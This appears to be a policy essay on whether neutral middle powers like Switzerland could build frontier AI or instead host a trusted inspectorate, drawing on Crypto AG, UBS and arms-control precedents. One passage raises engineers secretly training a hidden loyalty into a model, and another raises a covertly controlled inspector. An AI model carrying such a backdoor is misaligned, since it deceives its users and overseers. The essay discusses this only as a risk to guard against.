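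The United Arab Emirates has found it hard to work with both the United States and China. It has plenty of money and energy, and its leading AI company, G42, used equipment from China's Huawei. G42 agreed to remove the equipment under American pressure, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. Chatham House concludes that deliberately aligning with the United States or China is the most coherent strategy for many middle powers. Many have already chosen, and the American-led Pax Silica initiative on AI supply chains has 24 signatories, according to Brookings. The EU joined in late June 2026, after Washington cut its member states off from Anthropic's newest models earlier that month.

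Middle powers have some leverage of their own. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that control of a supply-chain bottleneck is valuable in almost every future it considers. Leicht's project would depend on such control. If Washington stopped chip sales, the coalition would withhold EUV machines and materials that American companies need. This might work, but a country that threatens to halt American chip production is hardly neutral any more, and a host that stays neutral by avoiding such disputes has little to bargain with.

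### Whether a neutral address means independence

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, many of which liked that it was Swiss. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it. They had the company sell many customers machines with weakened encryption, so that American and German analysts could read the messages. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Most of the company's staff didn't know who owned it. Journalists from The Washington Post and from German and Swiss television revealed the operation in 2020.

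A Swiss parliamentary inquiry then found that Swiss intelligence had known about the arrangement since 1993. Good Swiss laws would not have been enough to protect customers, because part of the Swiss state was benefiting from it. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they suspected the company had ties to the West. The company's neutral location persuaded smaller countries to trust it, but not the main rivals, whose trust a neutral AGI developer would need most.

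Someone who wanted to do the same with AI might not have to buy the developer. A few well-placed engineers could train a hidden loyalty into a model. The Apertus team's openness is a good defence, because outsiders can examine the data and code, and could in principle repeat the training. But anyone can misuse a powerful model whose weights and training recipe are public. A neutral developer of AGI would probably have to keep them secret, and customers would again have to trust a Swiss product they couldn't inspect.

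The Swiss government has also given way to open pressure. In February 2009, American prosecutors were threatening to indict UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, for helping Americans evade tax. The Swiss financial regulator ordered the bank to hand over data on about 300 clients immediately, although a Swiss court was still considering objections from some of them. Switzerland had strong bank secrecy laws, but UBS needed its American business. A Swiss AI developer that needed American chips would be in much the same position.

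### What surveys of trust show

People seem to trust some governments with AI more than others. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Across the countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China.

These numbers are only indirect evidence for neutrality. Pew didn't ask how foreigners saw any neutral country, and most EU members belong to NATO. Pew also asked about regulating AI, and the EU mostly regulates other countries' companies. People might trust the EU less if it were building AGI itself. Public trust in a government also doesn't show how careful its developers are. Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, came last in the AI Safety Index.

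*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They placed high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. They answered in 2019, before Anthropic existed and three years before ChatGPT, so the survey is now mainly of historical interest. None of the organisations they trusted most had tried to build a frontier model, and doing so would have exposed them to the same pressures as other developers.

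Trust could still affect outcomes by helping a developer recruit abroad or making its rivals less afraid of losing to it. The race model from 2016 gives a rough way to weigh that benefit against the added risk from another competitor. With μ = 1 and enmity at 0.4, going from two teams to three raises the average risk of disaster from 35% to 46%. Enmity would have to fall to about 0.28 to bring the risk back to 35%. A trusted newcomer might lower enmity that much if everyone were happy for it to win, but it wouldn't obviously make American and Chinese developers mind losing to each other any less. A developer two years behind would add much less danger, but its rivals would also have little reason to slow down for it.

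### Building models or inspecting them

Neutrality is more useful to an inspector than to a developer, because an inspector's main job is to produce findings that both sides believe. An inspector also can't dominate anyone and doesn't need 3 million chips. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals offering about $10 million, lists independent evaluation and the neutral verification of agreements among the roles open to middle powers.

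A neutral testing centre could first address the dispute over whose models are safer. CAISI's results would persuade more people in Beijing if a Swiss laboratory had obtained them, using unpublished tests approved by American and Chinese experts. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit training, the centre could also help check that each complied.

There are precedents in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency has been in Vienna since 1957, two years after Austria declared itself neutral. Austria hosts the agency but doesn't run its inspections, so the agency doesn't depend on Austria being powerful. Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory analyses samples for the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. That work made the laboratory a target. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers who had tried to hack the watchdog and were planning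 to go on to Spiez. An AI testing centre with access to frontier models would need much better security than a university.

It would also need a guaranteed right of access, which neutrality doesn't provide. After the Korean armistice of 1953, teams from Switzerland, Sweden, Poland and Czechoslovakia inspected ports to check that neither side was bringing in extra weapons. The teams depended on the cooperation of the armies they were watching, and left the ports in 1956 after the American-led command ended their work in the south.

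A neutral AI inspector could face the same problem. It could download Chinese open-weight models without permission, but it could test closed American ones only while the developer and the US government allowed it. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos less than two weeks before the June order took it away. An inspector in the middle of a test would have lost access too. Sending inspectors to the developer's offices would avoid exporting the weights, but the American deemed export rule could still keep foreign inspectors out. A treaty would have to exempt inspectors from such rules in both countries.

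An inspector could also be secretly controlled, as Crypto AG was, and could then clear one side's dangerous model or condemn the other's safe one. But inspection is easier to protect than development, because each side can put its own experts on the inspection team and repeat any test whose result it doubts. It can't easily repeat another developer's training run.

Projects like Apertus also help prepare people to inspect AI developers. Inspectors need to understand how developers train large models and where they might hide something, and the Swiss researchers have learned much of this by training one themselves. A neutral country would probably do more for safety by lending researchers with this experience to an inspectorate than by spending its whole budget to finish a distant third in frontier AI development.
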